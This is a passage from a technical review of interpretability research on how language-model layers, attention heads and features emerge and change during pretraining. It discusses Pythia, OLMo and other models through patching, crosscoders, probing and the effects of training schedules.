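They also found that the depth at which layers influenced later computation didn't increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* for Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models used more layers effectively, but the proportion stayed about the same. It also didn't rise for harder tasks or after training on long chains of reasoning.

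Curth and colleagues restricted the answer to a single token, which avoids averaging over the easy tokens in a longer answer. In their patching experiments, pretrained models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens when the problem involved a longer chain of family relationships. The effect was clearer after fine-tuning on the task, especially when the fine-tuning wasn't designed to preserve the model's general language ability. Averages over whole answers may therefore miss some cases where a model uses more layers for harder problems, and a model's use of its layers can change with its training objective.

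### Layers as an ensemble

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, offer an explanation for weak dependence. They suggest that most middle layers act like an ensemble, in which each layer makes a similar correction with a different error and the errors partly average out. If ℓ independent estimates have the same error variance, their average has 1/ℓ of that variance, so the part of the loss that comes from limited depth should fall roughly as

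```
loss from limited depth ∝ 1 / ℓ
```

Liu and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and data to about 200 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla models. The exponent for depth was 1.2 ± 0.3, which is compatible with 1. This exponent alone can't show that the layers act as an ensemble, because a network that approximates a smooth process in ever smaller steps can also follow a power law. They therefore looked at the layers' writes. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer made a smaller change of direction, and successive writes had little correlation, whereas steps along a smooth path would be expected to correlate.

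Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more layers. However, they tested only one pair of models.

Layers can depend on one another even when their changes of direction are small or their writes are uncorrelated. A layer may write what it does only because of what the layer below wrote, even if the two writes are at right angles. A small write can also have a large effect later if it moves a neuron past its activation threshold. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single regime fully explains the behaviour of the layers, since the first and last layers make large changes whatever the depth of the model.

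### Where the findings conflict

Dependence between layers can grow during training and still be weak in the later layers of the finished model. Kim and Lim mainly compare averages over depth with those at an early checkpoint, and the average can rise even if many later layers remain nearly independent. In Pythia-410M, the strongest components are in fairly early layers, which agrees with what Csordás and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B.

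Amber is harder to reconcile with that pattern. Its architecture resembles Llama's, but its blocks with the strongest components are between layers 27 and 30 of 32, and those with the weakest are between layers 3 and 6. These late layers may be among the few top layers that Csordás and colleagues also found to be exceptional. They also contribute to the final-layer jump, which could raise the component because larger writes have more effect on the layers that follow. Measuring the component at every layer would show whether the rest of Amber's second half is independent.

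In Pythia-410M at step 64,000, removing a layer changes the next layer's write by an average of 62 per cent of its length. This is in tension with the ensemble account, because members of a pure ensemble would write much the same without one another. But the figure is already 35 per cent in the untrained model, so only the increase is evidence of learned dependence. Part of that increase may reflect larger writes, or the next layer compensating for the removed one. The results therefore count against complete independence but don't show that most layers carry out successive steps of a computation.

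The architecture allows such steps. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic problems and found that later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. The effect was stronger when the training loss covered only the answers and not the unpredictable questions. The evidence is limited because they judged this by inspecting individual examples, but it suggests that the weak use of depth in large pretrained models comes at least partly from what they learn to predict.

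## Which mechanisms and features appear in which layers, and when?

The connected component shows how strongly layers interact, but not what they compute together. To find that out, researchers track individual attention heads or directions in the residual stream across checkpoints. They also have to distinguish when information appears from when later layers start to use it.

### Induction heads

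An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If a passage mentions "Marlow Finch" and later says "Marlow" again, the head raises the score of "Finch". To do this, it has to attend to the earlier "Finch", the token that followed the previous "Marlow". But the embedding of "Finch" doesn't include which token came before it, so an earlier layer has to add that information.

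The mechanism therefore needs two heads. A previous-token head in one layer copies information about each token into the residual stream of the next token. In a later layer, the induction head attends to positions where this added information matches the current token, and copies the token at those positions into the prediction. The two heads can't be in the same layer, since all heads in a layer read the same incoming state. The head in the earlier layer must also begin to form first, because the induction head has nothing to match without it.

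As *Start Making Sense(s)* recounts, Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads emerge at the same time as in-context learning (using earlier text to predict later text) markedly improves. Ablating the heads impaired in-context learning in models of different sizes and architectures. The ablations are better evidence than the timing that the heads contribute to in-context learning, because many parts of a model change early in training.

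### A task that models first get wrong

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed a less direct route from the text to the answer. Their prompts resemble "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They measured the model's preference by the logit difference:

```
logit difference = logit(Mary) - logit(John)
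```

Accuracy is the share of prompts for which this difference is positive, so guessing gives 50 per cent. In Pythia, accuracy starts near that level, falls well below it and later rises to almost 100 per cent. The lowest point, which the paper calls the floor, comes at step 2,000 in the 160- and 410-million-parameter models and at step 1,000 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

The model's general predictions improve during this period. In Pythia-160M, the loss on a fixed sample of text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Accuracy also fell below 50 per cent in all nine additional 160-million-parameter runs, which varied the random seed, the data order or the starting weights, so the dip is not an accident of one run.

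"Wrong" here refers only to the choice between the two names. At Pythia-160M's lowest point, the model gives "John" an average probability of 2.4 per cent and "Mary" 1.2 per cent, and its top token is neither name on nearly 99 per cent of prompts.

### Copying develops before suppression

To find what causes the wrong preference, Dahiya and Blondin selected heads whose removal helped the correct name on one set of prompts, then tested them on other names and sentence templates. They replaced each head's output at the last token with its average output on prompts in which no name was repeated. Averaging over many names avoids inserting a particular competing name. The logit difference rose by 0.80 in the 160-million-parameter model, 0.29 in the 410-million one and 0.38 in the 1-billion one.

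A head could raise the score of "John" without using the name itself, for instance by favouring any repeated word. To test for this, Dahiya and Blondin replaced only the information that these heads received from the first mention of the repeated name with information from a different name. The heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name at every floor, which shows that the heads use the identity of the name and copy it.

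The finished models also have a head that lowers the score of the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin identified it at the last checkpoint by finding the head whose replacement most reduced the logit difference, then traced it back through training. Counting layers from zero, it is in layer 8 of 12 in the smallest model, layer 12 of 24 in the next and layer 11 of 16 in the largest.

| Model | Accuracy at floor | Head's attention to second "John", floor → end | Logit difference at floor | Same, with mature head inserted |
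|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32% | 0.01 → 0.93 | −0.75 | +0.85 |
| Pythia-410M | 29% | 0.06 → 0.34 | −0.70 | +1.88 |
| Pythia-1B | 36% | 0.01 → 0.53 | −0.54 | +0.98 |

In Pythia-160M, the head's attention to the second "John" jumps to 0.85 within a thousand steps of the floor, as accuracy recovers. For the last column, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the floor checkpoint and left everything else unchanged. This closed 35 to 68 per cent of the gap between that checkpoint's logit difference and the finished model's.

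The transplant is also evidence about the other layers, because the mature head can work at the floor only if the residual stream already holds the information it needs, in roughly the directions it reads. At least some of that information was therefore present before the model's own head could use it. The information may be quite simple, though. In these prompts the repeated name is also the most recent one, so a head that attended to the latest name would do well without detecting any repetition.

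Replacing the head in the finished models lowers the logit difference by 1.6 to 2.7, but accuracy stays between 78 and 99 per cent, so other components must contribute. The experiments don't show why copying comes first. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once there is a copied name to suppress, or that the training data may determine the order.

### What patching a band of layers can locate

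Dahiya and Blondin also replaced the residual stream at single words, across a band of neighbouring layers. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the states at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 with those from a prompt that had "Alice" there instead. This raised the average logit difference from −0.75 to +0.20 at the floor, but lowered it from +3.79 to −0.33 at the end of training.

Random vectors of the same length gave almost identical results, so the effect comes from destroying the original state, not from inserting "Alice". Of the four positions tested, only the second "John" showed an effect that changed sign between the two checkpoints. Random replacement at the first "John" helped at both checkpoints, and at "Mary" it hurt at both.

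The state at the second "John" therefore matters at both checkpoints, but the model uses it differently. Early on it supports the wrong answer, and later the suppressing head attends to it. A probe for the name at this position might give the same result at both checkpoints and miss the change. However, the replacement removes the whole state, so it can't show which part of the information matters.

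To see whether depth matters, the researchers repeated the test in four bands of a separately trained 160-million-parameter model at step 2,000, shortly before its floor:

| Layers replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | +0.45 |
| 3–5 | +0.39 |
| 6–8 | +0.44 |
| 9–11 | +0.13 |

If the replacements are otherwise comparable, attention in layers 7 to 9 carries much of the harmful information from the state to other positions. Replacing the state after layer 6 helps about as much as replacing it at the start, while replacing it after layer 9 affects only the attention in layers 10 and 11 and helps much less. The result for layers 0 to 2 doesn't mean that those layers compute the harmful information, because replacing a state early also changes everything that later layers compute from it at that position.

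Similar reversals occur in larger Pythia models, two GPT-2 runs and OLMo-1B, although the early effect in OLMo-1B is tiny (+0.04, compared with −5.1 at the end). Dahiya and Blondin establish the copying-and-suppression explanation only for the three Pythia models in the first table.

### Heads that resolve ambiguous words

A model also has to combine words to work out meaning, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". *Start Making Sense(s)* compares how far apart a model places the two uses of "lamb" with how closely related people judge them to be. Distances from the 14-million-parameter Pythia model explain 15% of the variation in human ratings (R² = 0.15), and those from the 410-million-parameter model explain 52%. Agreement between people corresponds to 64%. Performance shifted markedly at about steps 1,000 and 2,000. The smallest model had nearly reached its final R² by step 2,000,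 while larger models kept improving.

The researchers then looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning. In the 14-million-parameter model, two heads in layer 3 attended more to that word as the score rose, and one ended with an average attention of 0.76. In the 410-million-parameter model, most such heads were in layers 1 to 4, with a few in layers 22 to 24. The heads that best tracked performance were generally in layer 1.

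This match in timing is weak evidence, since any head whose attention increased between steps 1,000 and 2,000 would track the score fairly well. Also, "marinated" comes right before "lamb", so an ordinary previous-token head would look like a specialist. The researchers therefore separated the two words with a phrase such as "kind of", and in other sentences used a verb to make the meaning clear. The heads in the smallest model were sensitive to these changes, but several heads in the larger one still attended to the right word.

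Attention to a word doesn't prove that the model uses it, because the head may pass on little information or later layers may ignore it. Ablating the heads gave more direct evidence, since it impaired disambiguation, particularly in the 14-million-parameter model. The smaller effect in the 410-million-parameter model may mean that other heads also disambiguate, which would fit the paper's conclusion that disambiguation relies on a collection of mechanisms.

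### Tracing factual recall through OLMo-7B

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) classified every attention head and MLP in OLMo-7B by its role in recalling facts. They used 160 facts, such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", and 40 checkpoints up to step 200,000, plus the final model.

They extracted an information-flow route for each token the model predicts. The method treats the model as a graph in which attention heads and MLPs pass vectors to one another. It starts at the output and works backwards, estimating how much each incoming vector contributes to the sum at each point. It keeps connections whose contribution exceeds a threshold, then repeats the procedure for the components those connections come from. The components that remain form the route for that token. The method removes nothing from the model, so later layers have no missing component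 to compensate for, but it also can't show whether the prediction would fail without a given component.

A component's role depends on the tokens whose routes include it:

| Role | Where the component contributes |
|---|---|
| General | All tokens of the sentences, averaged over all facts |
| Entity | Subjects and answers, but not general |
| Relation-answer | Answers for one type of fact, such as capitals, and neither of the above |
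| Fact-answer | The answer to a single fact, and none of the above |

A head has a role if it is in the routes for more than 10 per cent of the relevant tokens, so "general" is a loose label. If every word of the example about Canada is one token, a head that contributes only to "Ottawa" scores 1/7, or 0.14, which is above the threshold. A head that did this for most facts in sentences this short would count as general even though it contributed only to answers.

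The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 of the model's 1,024. General heads rose from 94 to 233, relation-answer heads from 8 to 78, and fact-answer heads from 11 to 99. General heads were also the most stable. They had a 95 per cent chance of keeping their role from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 48 per cent for fact-answer heads. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model first relies on general heads and later develops specialised ones.

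The counts support this, but the difference in stability follows partly from how the scores are defined. A general score averages over all the tokens of 160 facts, so a small change in one route hardly affects it. A fact-answer score depends on the few tokens of one answer, so a single contribution crossing the threshold can change the role. Hakimi and colleagues also emphasise that only about 20 per cent of fact-answer heads overlap between the last two models they compare (heads in both sets divided by heads in either). But those models are far apart, at about 0.8 and 2.7 trillion tokens, so the low overlap doesn't show rapid turnover at the end of training.

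Heads in the early and late layers changed roles often, while those in layers 10 to 18 were comparatively stable. Skean and colleagues found that the middle layers of Pythia changed shape the most. Both findings can be true, because a head can stay in the same routes while the states it reads and writes become more compressed.

The MLPs mostly remained general. Around 150 billion tokens into training, when accuracy passed 80 per cent, many moved to relation-answer roles, but specialised MLPs usually became general again. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this apparent stability may come from their method. They used a 90 per cent threshold for MLPs, and each MLP contains thousands of neurons, which makes it more likely than a single head to contribute to every kind of token.

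The first checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, whereas the copying and suppression phases in Pythia were over within about 10 billion. The study therefore describes how a model that already predicts text fairly well reorganises factual recall. The researchers could not repeat the study on Pythia, because its attention and MLPs run in parallel and the method requires them to run in sequence.

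### How a crosscoder follows a feature

Heads and MLPs are fixed parts of the architecture, but the information they pass on need not match those parts. Crosscoders instead fit one set of features, or directions in a layer's state, to several checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* gives the calculation. With x_c for the state of a token at checkpoint c,

```
f    = ReLU( Σ_c E_c x_c + b )
x̂_c  = D_c f + b_c
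loss = Σ_c ||x_c - x̂_c||² + Σ_c Σ_i f_i ||D_c,i||
```

The first line combines the states from all the checkpoints into one list of feature strengths, f. The second rebuilds each checkpoint's state from f, using a separate matrix D_c for each checkpoint. The loss penalises errors in the rebuilt states, and its last term penalises the use of many features at once. Column i of D_c is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c, and its length shows how strongly the feature is present there. If the length is 0 at the first checkpoint and 2 at the second, the feature is new at the second.

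A feature can be present without affecting the task that a researcher cares about. *Crosscoding Through Time* therefore estimates each feature's indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference for the correct answer would fall if the feature were set to zero. The relative indirect effect then divides the size of this effect by the total over all checkpoints:

```
RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|
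```

The measure shows when a feature matters most but not how much it matters. Effects of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06 at three checkpoints give shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and so do effects ten times as large. Using absolute values also hides changes of sign. A feature that lowers the correct answer's score by 0.4 at one checkpoint and raises it by 0.4 at another gets equal shares at both and looks unchanged, although its role has reversed, as the state at the second "John" did.

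### Features that emerge, persist or vanish

The study fitted crosscoders to Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B, and tested the features on subject-verb agreement. Pythia-1B's accuracy on this task rose from near chance after 128 million tokens to above 90 per cent after 4 billion. The table shows how the effect of some features is divided among three later checkpoints.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
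|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features that appear early in training tend to respond to particular words or fragments, and later ones to grammatical classes. New features continued to appear after 4 billion tokens, when accuracy had levelled off, so the model kept changing how it did a task it already did well. In BLOOM, some features that first responded to one language were replaced by features shared across several. By the last checkpoint, languages written in the Latin alphabet shared more of their most important features than before, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

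The descriptions depend on people inspecting the texts that activate a feature most strongly, which the researchers acknowledge is partly subjective. The indirect effects are also approximated from gradients rather than measured by removing every feature.

The crosscoders cover only the middle layer of each model, which is the main limit on what they can show about the role of each layer. A feature that disappears from the middle layer may have moved to another one, and a feature that seems new may already have existed in a lower layer. Fitting one crosscoder across several layers and checkpoints could distinguish these cases, since a crosscoder can take any set of states as input.

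In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) also used crosscoders and found that most features begin to form around a specific point in training, while more complex ones emerge later. They connect this to earlier evidence for two phases of training, one for learning statistics of the text and one for learning features. Their attribution analysis also links changes in features to task performance. Both studies suggest that simpler features form first, although crosscoders may also detect simpler features more easily.

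### Information that becomes harder to read

Probing is another way to find out when information appears. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) probed five BERT-type models over 2 million training steps for nine properties, including parts of speech, topic and sentiment. Most of the gain in syntax came between steps 1,000 and 10,000, within the first 0.5 per cent of training. Recognition of names of people and places kept improving after step 100,000.

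Accuracy was a poor guide to how much the models had learned. Even with random weights, the probes scored above 60 per cent on parts of speech, probably because they could memorise the fixed embedding of each word. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore also measured codelength, the number of bits needed to describe the probe and its remaining errors:

```
codelength = bits for the labels, given the probe + bits for the probe
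```

A property that a simple probe can recover has a short code. If one model needs 200 bits for the labels and 300 for the probe, and a later one needs 200 and 100, accuracy may be the same, but a simpler probe can recover the information from the later model. For parts of speech, codelength kept falling after accuracy levelled off.

Information about a word can also become harder to read from a model as pretraining continues. *Model Internal Sleuthing* probed checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B for each word's lemma, or dictionary form (such as "walk" for "walked"), and its inflection (such as past tense). Inflection was already easy to read in the earliest checkpoints, and accuracy improved only slightly after that. Accuracy for the lemma was highest early in training and then tended to decline, even as the models got better at predicting text. It also declined from earlier to later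 layers.

To test for memorisation, the researchers gave every word form a random label and trained the same probes on these labels. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

```
selectivity = accuracy on real labels - accuracy on random labels
```

For lemmas, selectivity (accuracy on real labels minus accuracy on random ones) rose slowly during training while accuracy fell. For example, if accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.80 on real labels and from 0.90 to 0.72 on random ones, selectivity would rise from 0 to 0.08. The probe recovers fewer lemmas but relies less on recognising the exact word form. The fall in accuracy therefore suggests that the states hold less directly readable information about which token they came from, which may no longer be useful to the model at that point. It doesn't mean that the model understands words less well.

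The researchers also added vectors to the states of finished models to change a word's inflection, for example from "-ed" to "-ing". This usually worked, but they judged success by whether their own classifier changed its answer, not by whether the model predicted different text. The experiment therefore shows again that the information is readable, but it doesn't test whether later layers respond to it.

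### How much of a layer's state does the model need?

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, compared what is present, readable and used in the same states. They studied four decoders (three Pythia models and OLMo-1B) and three encoders, each at eight checkpoints and six layers. They decomposed the activations at each layer into directions called concepts and gave each concept a weight between 0 and 1. They then rebuilt the activations using this set of weights, called a mask, and ran the rest of the model on them.

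The training of a mask balances two aims:

```
loss = damage to a chosen target + λ × sum of the weights
```

The second term favours masks that keep little. The researchers varied only what the mask had to preserve. One mask had to preserve the activations themselves. Another had to preserve what a fitted map, much like a tuned lens, could read from them through the model's output head. A third had to preserve the prediction the model makes after running its remaining layers. The table gives the median over the seven models.

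| Target | Weight kept | Error in the activations | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 73.0% | 0.215 | 0.37 points |
| Readable prediction | 83.4% | 0.270 | 0.47 points |
| Model's own prediction | 6.6% | 0.959 | 0.80 points |

Replacing every activation with the average would give an error of 1. The masks in the last row therefore discard almost all the variation in the activations and still barely change the prediction. As in the last-layer experiments by Li and colleagues, the largest directions are not necessarily the most useful.

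The result doesn't establish that the remaining 6.6 per cent produces the prediction by itself. If replacing all the activations at a layer with their average also changed the prediction very little, even an empty mask would be sufficient there. The small masks are therefore informative only to the extent that they outperform that baseline. Bernas and colleagues also point out that other directions might preserve the same prediction, so a sufficient set may not be unique.

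They then asked where in the stack the masks disturb the prediction most, and whether this changes during training. Numbering the sampled layers from 1 to 6, they computed a centre weighted by the KL divergence that the mask causes at each layer:

```
centre = Σ_r r × KL_r / Σ_r KL_r
```

The centre is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect. If only layers 1 and 6 had an effect and their effects were equal, it would be 3.5, and doubling the effect at layer 6 would move it to 4.3. The centre moved towards later layers in six of the seven models with masks that preserve activations (by a median of 0.34) and in all seven with masks that preserve the readable prediction (by a median of 0.25). The pattern differed between models with masks chosen to preserve the model's own prediction.

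These shifts are modest, at about a third and a quarter of the distance between neighbouring sampled layers, and each model comes from a single training run. The centre shows where imperfect copies of the activations do the most damage relative to other layers. A rise in the centre doesn't mean that concepts move up through the network, because it would rise if later layers became more sensitive to errors or if their activations became harder to rebuild.

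Bernas and colleagues caution against reading their curves as onset times, because they set no threshold for when a concept becomes sufficient and don't track individual concepts between checkpoints. In Pythia, for example, masking disturbed the prediction more as training went on. Masking has less to disturb in an early model whose predictions depend mainly on token frequencies, so a small effect at an early checkpoint is not evidence that the model already uses a compact set of concepts.

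## How general are the changes, and what drives them?

Most of the results so far come from one training run per model. If a second run with different starting weights went through the same changes in a different order, those results would describe particular networks and not pretraining in general. Even if every run followed the same order, the cause could be uninteresting, such as a learning-rate schedule they all share.

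### Fifty runs of the smaller Pythia models

To find out how much depends on chance, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained five Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, nine more times each in *PolyPythias*, making ten runs per size with the originals. The 45 new runs use the original code, settings and text, but different random seeds for the starting weights and the data order. The code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so the sequences also differ between runs.

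Runs of the same size nearly always reached similar accuracy, but they often answered individual questions differently. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa:

```
κ = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

κ measures how much two runs agree beyond chance. If they give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of questions and chance alone would produce 25 per cent, κ is 0.5. On two science benchmarks, κ with the original run peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000. The researchers suspect the early peak occurs because all the models start out choosing the same wrong answers.

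They also probed the models for seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech and sentiment. In every seed, the scores began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. This is good evidence that the timing is consistent across seeds, but not that the same layers encode each property, because each probe reads a learned weighted sum of all the layers. Two runs could encode parts of speech at different depths and produce the same curve.

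### Phases in the weights, and two runs that went wrong

Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for phases using only the weights. They described each checkpoint by 14 statistics of its parameters, such as the average norm of the weight matrices and the spread of their singular values. They fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which treats a sequence of observations as the output of a system that moves between a few hidden states. With five states, almost every run passed through them in the same order. The table gives the average step of each transition.

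| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31M | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160M | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410M (without two outliers) | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

The transitions are weaker evidence for distinct phases than they appear to be in the table. The researchers chose five states for every model size, and a five-state model will usually divide a smooth drift into five pieces. In the 14-million-parameter model, the final four states each last between 33,000 and 36,000 steps, as we would expect if a steady drift were cut into equal parts. The early first transition is harder to explain this way. The statistics also cover the whole network, so we can't tell from them which layers changed.

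Only two of the fifty runs clearly departed from the usual path, both training models with 410 million parameters. Their training loss spiked, their accuracy dropped suddenly, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They entered the third state early, never made the usual transition to the fourth, and later returned to an earlier state. During this period, the largest singular values of their weights grew and then fell sharply.

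The researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably, even though the weights departed from the usual path long before accuracy did. The full sequence of states explains 99 per cent of the variance in final accuracy among the 410-million-parameter runs, but there are only ten runs, and this figure mostly reflects the difference between two extreme outliers and the rest. The original Pythia-410M, which many layer studies use, is not one of the outliers. The collection contains no repeat runs of models larger than 410 million parameters.

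### The same behaviour without the same layers

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, asked whether training follows a similar course in networks that aren't transformers. They trained a Pythia-style transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model, each with six seeds and 130 to 169 million parameters. Mamba and RWKV have no attention over earlier tokens and instead carry a running state forward through the text. For each seed, the three architectures received the same sequences in the same order. The researchers added existing Pythia and GPT-2 checkpoints, for a total of 1,418, and modelled the log-probability that each checkpoint gives to a word as

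```
log p_model ≈ b_0 + b_1 log p(word) + b_5 log p(word | previous four words) + b_s similarity
```

The three predictors are the word's overall frequency, its five-gram probability, and how close its meaning is to that of its context. Every architecture went through three phases. In the first, the weight on frequency, b_1, rose sharply. In the second, b_1 fell while the weight on five-gram probability, b_5, rose. In the third, all the weights changed more slowly. The predictors explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variance at the peak of b_1 and at least half later on. The new runs stopped after 4,000 steps, or about 2 billion tokens, so the result for Mamba and RWKV covers only as much text as Pythia's first thousand steps.

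Consistent behaviour across models doesn't show that the same layers produce it. Mamba has no attention heads, so even if attention heads produce these phases in Pythia, something else must produce them in Mamba. The layers' roles can differ even within one architecture, because the final state is a sum of contributions, and different combinations can give the same total. Suppose that two runs of a two-layer model both raise the logit of "the" by 2. In one run, layer 1 contributes 1.5 and layer 2 contributes 0.5, and in the other the shares are reversed. The outputs are identical, but the logit lens would show three quarters of the increase after layer 1 in the first run and only a quarter in the second.

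*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four runs of a small model component by component, measuring how each attention head responds to slight changes in the data. The large-scale arrangement of token patterns is very similar across the four runs, and the largest differences appear once the patterns begin to separate. Results agree less reliably across model families. For example, Kim and Lim found that selecting layers for removal by similarity often gives the same layers as selecting them by connected components in Pythia, but not in Amber.

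### Tokens seen or updates made?

A model trained for longer has seen more text and received more updates, and a single run can't separate the effects of the two. Michaelov and colleagues found that token count doesn't explain the timing of their phases any better than step count. Their own models processed about 0.5 million tokens per step, against Pythia's 2 million, so if token count determined the timing, they should have needed about four times as many steps as Pythia to enter the phases. They generally needed fewer. The final-layer jump was larger after 200,000 updates than after 20,000 on the same text, which is also evidence that its growth doesn't depend on token count alone.

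Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, separated the two more systematically. They trained two-layer models on a billion tokens with different batch sizes B (the number of sequences per update) and context sizes C (the number of tokens per sequence). To detect induction heads, they repeated a random sequence and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that had followed the current one the first time. The number of updates U before these heads emerged fitted

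```
U = e^13.26 / ( B^0.37 · C^0.62 )
```

Both exponents would be 0 if only the number of updates mattered and 1 if only the number of tokens mattered. The fitted values lie in between, so a model trained with larger batches reaches the event in fewer updates but after more tokens. With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With batches of 64 sequences, it gives about 1,700 updates, or 110 million tokens. Model size was not a significant predictor.

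The data affected the strength of induction heads more clearly than their timing. When Aoyama and colleagues raised the share of text chunks that contained repeated word pairs, with batch and context size fixed, the heads grew faster and became stronger. The correlation between this share and when the heads emerged was −0.64, which was not statistically significant, possibly because there were too few conditions. Induction heads didn't form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

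### Why the learning-rate warm-up gets in the way

Pythia's warm-up ends at step 1,430, close to both the reorganisation of the unembedding and the peak of the preference for the wrong name. The schedule could produce such a coincidence by itself, because the learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. If it rises linearly to its maximum, the total movement allowed by step t of the warm-up, counted in updates at the full rate, is

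```
full-rate updates = t² / (2 × 1,430)
```

This comes to about 92 at step 512, 350 at step 1,000, and 1,285 at step 2,000, after the warm-up has ended. The interval between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 therefore allows 2.7 times as much movement as all the training before it. Later thousand-step intervals allow nearly the same amount for a while, and then less as the rate decays. A measure of change between neighbouring checkpoints could rise, level off and fall for this reason alone, without the model entering a new phase of learning.

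One of the measures in *PolyPythias* roughly follows the learning-rate schedule, as Van der Wal and colleagues note. The angle between probes from successive checkpoints increases up to about step 1,000, stays high until about step 10,000 and then declines. Repeating the run with new seeds can't show whether the schedule causes this pattern, because every seed has the same schedule.

A controlled run would keep the starting weights, data order, batch size and peak learning rate fixed and change only the length of the warm-up. Suppose an event happens at step 1,000 in the original run, and the new run halves the warm-up from 1,430 steps to 715. If the event depends on the number of updates, it should stay at step 1,000. If it depends on the total movement the learning rate allows, it should come at about step 707, when the new run has had the equivalent of 350 updates at the peak rate, as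 the original had by step 1,000. If it happens at a fixed fraction of the warm-up, it should come at step 500. Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart for this test, with none between steps 512 and 1,000. A second set of runs would change the batch size to separate the effect of tokens from that of updates, and each condition would need several seeds.

He and colleagues included a run with the same halved warm-up, but the event they measured in their small models came at around step 64, so the result doesn't show what happens at step 1,000.

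### Slowing attention in the upper layers

Schedules usually apply to the whole network, but an experimenter can also slow learning in only some layers. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Less Is More* to test whether upper layers can specialise too early. Attention in an upper layer compares states that the lower layers have built. If it becomes very selective while those states are still changing, it may fix on features that later move or disappear.

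The softmax makes such a mistake hard to undo. A position's attention weight p increases with its own score at a rate of p(1 − p). With attention spread evenly over 21 positions, this rate is about 0.045. If one wrong position has a weight of 0.98 and the other twenty, including the right one, have 0.001 each, the rate for the right one is about 0.001. The same small increase in its score then raises its weight by about one forty-fifth as much.

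Zhu and colleagues trained a 20-layer GPT-style model with 270 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of text. Early in training, they multiplied the learning rate of the query and key matrices in the upper half of the layers by 0.25. These matrices determine where attention goes. The value matrices, the MLPs, the embeddings and everything in the lower half kept their normal rate.

The multiplier stays in place until attention in the lower half has matured, as measured by the average share of that attention going to the most recent earlier occurrence of the same token. Once this share is at least 0.005 at three evaluations in a row, the multiplier returns to 1 over the next 1 per cent of training. The return begins no earlier than 3 per cent of the way through training and no later than 12 per cent. In the main runs, it happened at about 4 per cent.

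Across three seeds, the change lowered final perplexity from 26.80 to 26.30. The model reached the baseline's final loss with 13 per cent fewer tokens, and its average score on seven benchmarks rose by 0.41 percentage points. The table compares the main method with several controls, each measured once against its own matched baseline.

| Change to training | Change in final perplexity |
|---|---|
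| Slow upper queries and keys, release by the maturity rule | −0.59 |
| Same, release at 3% of training | −0.51 |
| Same, release at 6% of training | −0.47 |
| Penalise selective upper attention instead | −0.06 |
| Halve the learning rate of the whole model | +4.57 |

The last control rules out the explanation that the original learning rate was too high everywhere. The penalty made upper attention less selective but gave only a small gain, so preventing early selectivity doesn't fully explain the benefit. The release rule seems to matter little, because a fixed release at 3 per cent keeps most of the benefit and the rule's threshold is low. A head that spread its attention evenly would already score 0.002 at the 500th token if that token had occurred before.

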